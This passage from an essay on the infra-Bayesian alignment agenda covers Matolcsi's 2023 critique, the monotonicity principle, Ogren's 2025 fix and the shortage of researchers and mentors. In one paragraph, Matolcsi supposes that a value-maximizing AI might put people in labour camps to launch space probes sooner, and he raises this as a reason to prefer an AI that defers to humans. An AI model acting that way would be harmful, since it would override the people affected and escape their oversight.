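| Problem | Matolcsi's view in February 2023 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| A fully general prior can't be computed, and learning from it is very slow | Not attempted | An efficient method for one kind of bandit problem (2026) |
| Some actions do irreversible harm | Needs a separate theory | Not covered, because regret bounds assume there are no such traps |
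| The true environment isn't among the hypotheses | An improvement of unclear size | Regret bounds for bandits (2024) and a wider class of problems (2025) |
| Agents have to learn about one another | Only very preliminary results | Separate guarantees for each player in the haggling project (2024) |
| Predictors, as in Newcomb's problem | Handled well | Gelb's formal treatment (2025) |
| No computation can count as worse than nothing | Built deeply into physicalism | Marcus Ogren's new definitions (2025) |

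The regret bounds are the best answer to the complaint about results, though Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results limit what efficient methods can achieve. Kosoy has said that she spent a year mostly on regret bounds for bandits and made little progress on the open problems in physicalism. Because there were so few researchers, answering one of Matolcsi's criticisms meant putting off others.

Matolcsi did think the founders were working on a real problem. In a technical companion to the review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023), he describes an agent with two actions, one of which is always worse. Nothing the agent does affects its observations, so it should always choose the better action. But the observations keep spelling out a message in Morse code, offering a long run of rewards if the agent chooses the worse action until a certain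 turn. When that turn comes, there is no reward, and the observations spell out an apology and the same offer with a later date.

If the agent's prior gives a fair amount of weight to hypotheses on which the current message is true, and almost none to any other hypothesis that predicts such a message, the best Bayesian policy can be to pay repeatedly for most of the agent's life. None of the agent's hypotheses contains a permanent trap, so it could learn any environment it considers, but the true environment is not among them. Matolcsi judged the guarantees that infra-Bayesianism could offer in such cases "pretty weak", but found it plausible that the theory was getting closer to the question.

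### Do real AI systems resemble ideal agents?

The learning-theoretic agenda assumes that powerful AI systems will approximate some ideal agent that is simpler to study. Matolcsi illustrates this with chess. Nobody can examine the neurons of Garry Kasparov or the program AlphaZero and predict how they will answer an opening. But both approximate minimax, a strategy that works through every possible line of play. One can prove that minimax never falls for the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate that catches beginners, and so expect the same of any strong player.

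Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would be close enough to an ideal agent for infra-Bayesianism to help. He imagined them as about as capable as Napoleon and Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, combined, with an immense ability to copy themselves. Napoleon pursued some goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but a British general who understood the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would not have predicted Napoleon's movements any better. Matolcsi expected the first such AI to be a similar but stranger collection of makeshift methods.

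According to Matolcsi, Kosoy answered that understanding the theory would still give useful insights into real systems if people viewed them as approximations. She hoped that people might build the first transformative AI on principles they understood, or work out a mathematical theory of deep learning that showed in what ways it approximates an ideal agent. Matolcsi was sceptical of both. Their disagreement is about what kinds of AI people will build and how soon, which a regret bound can't settle. Someone choosing a research topic still has to take a position on it, and a person who agrees with Matolcsi has little reason to learn about a-measures, however good the explanation.

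### The rule that nothing is worse than nothing

Matolcsi had the most mixed feelings about physicalism, because he found its questions more interesting than the others. One such question is what makes a hypothesis simple. In AIXI, even a correct theory of physics needs a long description of where the agent is in the universe, and physicalism avoids the need for that description.

It also suggests how an AI that cares about people could still have something to value if it read a chemistry textbook and concluded that there are only atoms. A physicalist agent values computations, which remain in its model however far it refines its physics. Matolcsi took it as a good sign that a theory built for one problem also helped with another, though he was uncomfortable with the idea that everything valuable is a computation.

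Matolcsi's most serious objection was to the monotonicity principle, the rule that running more programs can only make the agent happier. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), he argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same rule if one accepts the fairly natural moral assumption that torturing a thousand perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way is less than a thousand times as bad as torturing one.

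Suppose someone offers the agent a deal in which it creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years, and a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it acts as if vast numbers of copies of this person were already suffering in this way, for example inside quarks. If it assumes a trillion copies, and the badness grows with the square root of their number, one more copy adds √(10¹² + 1) − √(10¹²), or about half a millionth of the badness of the first. Ice cream is good, so the worst case contains no hidden copies of the child enjoying it, and the agent counts it in full and accepts the deal. In physicalism, running the same computation twice is no different from running it once, so the additional torture adds no badness.

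Kosoy replied that the rule follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectured that these properties were important for learning, but didn't know whether they were necessary. She repeated that she was proposing directions to investigate, and wasn't calling for anyone to build a powerful AI on these assumptions right away. She also mentioned other ways to explain or avoid the rule, including an idea she calls transcartesian agents.

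In earlier discussions with Matolcsi, Kosoy had also argued that the reachable universe is probably finite, so an agent that makes room for a hell gives up the chance to put a heaven there. Matolcsi answered that such an agent would still put everyone on Earth in labour camps if that let it launch its space probes slightly sooner and fill more of the universe with happy computations. He distrusted any AI that maximizes a fixed set of values, and preferred one that would report a surprising discovery to people and wait for instructions. Kosoy thought that working out the mathematics usually clarified such questions better than philosophical argument did, and accepted that it might prove his objections right.

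Matolcsi saw no way to remove the rule without changing the whole machinery. Two years later, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) changed part of that machinery. For each way the physical universe could be, a physicalist hypothesis includes a set of mathematical answers consistent with it. If every member of the set gives 7 × 9 as 63, something in that universe has worked it out. A smaller set means more computations have run, and a set with one member means all of them have.

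In the original bridge transform, Murphy could always shrink the set, which produced the monotonicity principle. Ogren's "conservative" version starts from only the largest sets the physics allows, so Murphy can't freely assume that every computation is running. An agent can then treat some computations as worse than nothing. This directly answers Matolcsi's strongest objection, but leaves open whether agents learn as well without the properties Kosoy wanted to keep. More than a year after Ogren's post appeared, nobody had commented on it.

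### Who was put off

Matolcsi advised new researchers to choose a problem about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and try to build their own framework for it. They would probably fail, but would then understand much better why Kosoy and Appel made the choices they did. He regretted not spending at least a few weeks on this himself. He recommended a shorter independent attempt for people interested in non-realizability, where he thought the theory might offer real insight. He advised people interested in physicalism not to look closely at infra-Bayesianism at first, because the monotonicity principle comes mostly from the infra-Bayesian way of thinking and might not arise in a different theory. He suggested that anyone who still wanted to study infra-Bayesianism wait for the textbook, which he had heard might be out in a few months.

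Newcomers were likely to come across this advice. Matolcsi's review has 109 points on LessWrong, almost as many as the opening post of the 2020 sequence, and the MATS page for Kosoy's applicants links to the review.

If doubt were the main limit, people would leave after they understand the theory, not before. An exchange under the review shows this happening. A commenter argued that the Nirvana trick adds nothing to Newcomb's problem, because whoever sets up the infinite reward has already decided which cases the agent should ignore. Kosoy replied that a better formulation removes the infinite reward, and she thought it was more important how well an agent learns when it plays such games repeatedly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can learn the original Newcomb's problem but fails to reach the best reward in some other games with predictors. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches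 it, as long as nothing depends on what the agent would do in a situation that can't arise.

The commenter wanted agents to handle that last kind of problem too. Kosoy suspected this was impossible, because an agent that learns has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, so it can't also keep following the plan that the hypothesis recommended for that case. The commenter took one insight from this, that the usual decision theories ignore learning. But the clear explanation also helped them decide not to study the theory in depth, because they concluded that they and Kosoy disagreed too fundamentally about philosophy for that to be worthwhile.

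Matolcsi's review was probably most persuasive to people who had learned enough to choose between this theory and something else. That group is small, but it is the most likely to produce independent contributors. The review didn't cause a sudden drop in activity, since the tag has 15 more posts from the remaining ten months of 2023. Gergely Szucs, who was in the same cohort as Matolcsi, carried on. Doubt about the theory also doesn't explain why some readers gave up after a few posts, before they could form an opinion.

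### Mentoring time and money

The dates of the posts under the tag fit this explanation fairly well. The busiest year was 2023, with 18 posts. At least nine came from Kosoy's first MATS cohort, the ALTER prize or John Wentworth's contest, including Wentworth's two announcements. Both competitions had ended by 2024, when the number of posts fell to five. All three contributors whom the founders supervised came through MATS.

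A simple illustration shows how few people this route could produce. Suppose Kosoy had taken two to four scholars a year for five years, the number she planned for the programme she cancelled in 2025. The number who go on to contribute is

5 × (scholars per year) × (share who stay).

Only one of her five known scholars, Szucs, stayed. Because this sample is small, the table also gives results for half and twice that share.

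| Scholars per year | One in ten stay | One in five stay | Two in five stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If one in five scholars stayed on as contributors, Kosoy would have needed ten scholars a year to end up with ten contributors. She is known to have mentored at MATS in only two winters. With three scholars in each, that rate gives 1.2 contributors. This is close to the actual number, but the rate was calculated from the same scholars, so the match doesn't confirm it. The table also overstates the number of independent contributors, because someone who stays may keep working closely with Kosoy, as Szucs did.

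Stipends cost less than employing the people who stay. Three months at the rate MATS paid in 2024 cost $14,400 per scholar, or $72,000 for each one who stays if four out of five leave. Those who stay then need a salary every year, and Kosoy's request for money to employ a third researcher raised nothing. When she advertised places with her in the 2026 PIBBSS summer fellowship, she wrote that exceptional fellows might be offered a further paid fellowship at CORAL, depending on funding. A mathematician who could take a secure academic job instead would need to be very keen on the theory to accept those terms.

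Money and mentoring were probably not the only limits, though, since qualified people didn't rush to apply when either was on offer. The $50,000 ALTER prize got one entry, and Kosoy called interest in her 2025 programme "modest" before she knew she couldn't fund it. In an undated post, *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, Kosoy told people who wanted to work on problems with her that they might get a significantly larger share of her time. No contributor is known to have come through this offer.

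Mentors also don't have to be founders. Rapoport supervised 14 people in one stream, more than three times as many as the largest group Kosoy planned for 2025. So Kosoy's time strictly limited the number of projects that needed her expertise, but other people could have supervised simpler ones.

### Problems a newcomer can finish

Kosoy has said for years that there is plenty to do. The 2020 sequence advertised "shovel-ready" work, and in her offer of collaboration she said that there were now more such problems. In 2025, she wrote that the agenda had many shovel-ready directions to pursue in parallel and needed more researchers. She repeated this in her advertisement for the 2026 fellowship.

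The numbers support her, at least on the supply of topics. She gave nine examples in 2025, enough to last between two and five years if two to four scholars a year took one each. At least three of them belong to infra-Bayesianism, including an extension of the bridge transform from finite to infinite settings and a diagram notation for credal sets. If every topic was as ready as she suggested, there was a shortage of people rather than topics.

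A problem that is ready to start may still be very hard to finish. Malyasova could complete her project because Kosoy had already stated the claims to prove, but the haggling project left its main conjecture open, and the attempts at an infra-Bayesian logic failed.

Kosoy gave another example in her exchange about Newcomb's problem. At the time, nobody had a learning algorithm with a good regret bound for problems in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and Murphy controls part of what happens. She pointed out that if one doesn't care how long learning takes, an easy solution is to treat every policy as a separate slot machine and try them all. But this ignores all the regularities in the world, which the agent is supposed to learn.

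The easy solution is impractical even in a small case. Suppose that in each round the agent sees one of two signals and then picks one of two actions. Over five rounds, there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 sequences of signals after which it has to act. That makes 2⁶² possible policies, more than four quintillion, and trying one a second would take over a hundred billion years. A newcomer could prove that this method works in the long run, but the result would be of little use. Finding a useful algorithm is a research problem that might take an expert years.

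Working from Kosoy's lists also can't directly make someone an independent contributor, because the questions are hers. It is good training, but scholars eventually have to find their own questions, and a three-month fellowship leaves little time for that. Matolcsi's advice to start alone would give people practice at finding them. Wyeth, who arrived at similar mathematics from his own research on AIXI, perhaps came closest to what Matolcsi had in mind.

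Kosoy's nine examples were all theoretical, but the problem in Rapoport's stream was to turn existing definitions into a small working program. More projects like Rapoport's would suit people who can't yet prove new theorems, though they would probably do little to answer the theory's open questions.

AI systems that prove theorems may change which problems are worth giving to newcomers. GPT-6 Astra's contribution to Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper resembles the work of a scholar who fills in the details of one of Kosoy's sketches. If models can do this reliably, Kosoy would need fewer scholars to write proofs, but newcomers would lose some of the tasks through which they have learned the theory. She would still need people who can choose good definitions, decide which results matter and notice when a proof addresses the wrong question. Kosoy and Pathak, who both had years of research experience,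 did this work themselves. Kosoy's advertisement for the 2026 fellowship, which came before that paper, required applicants to have proved non-trivial original theorems.
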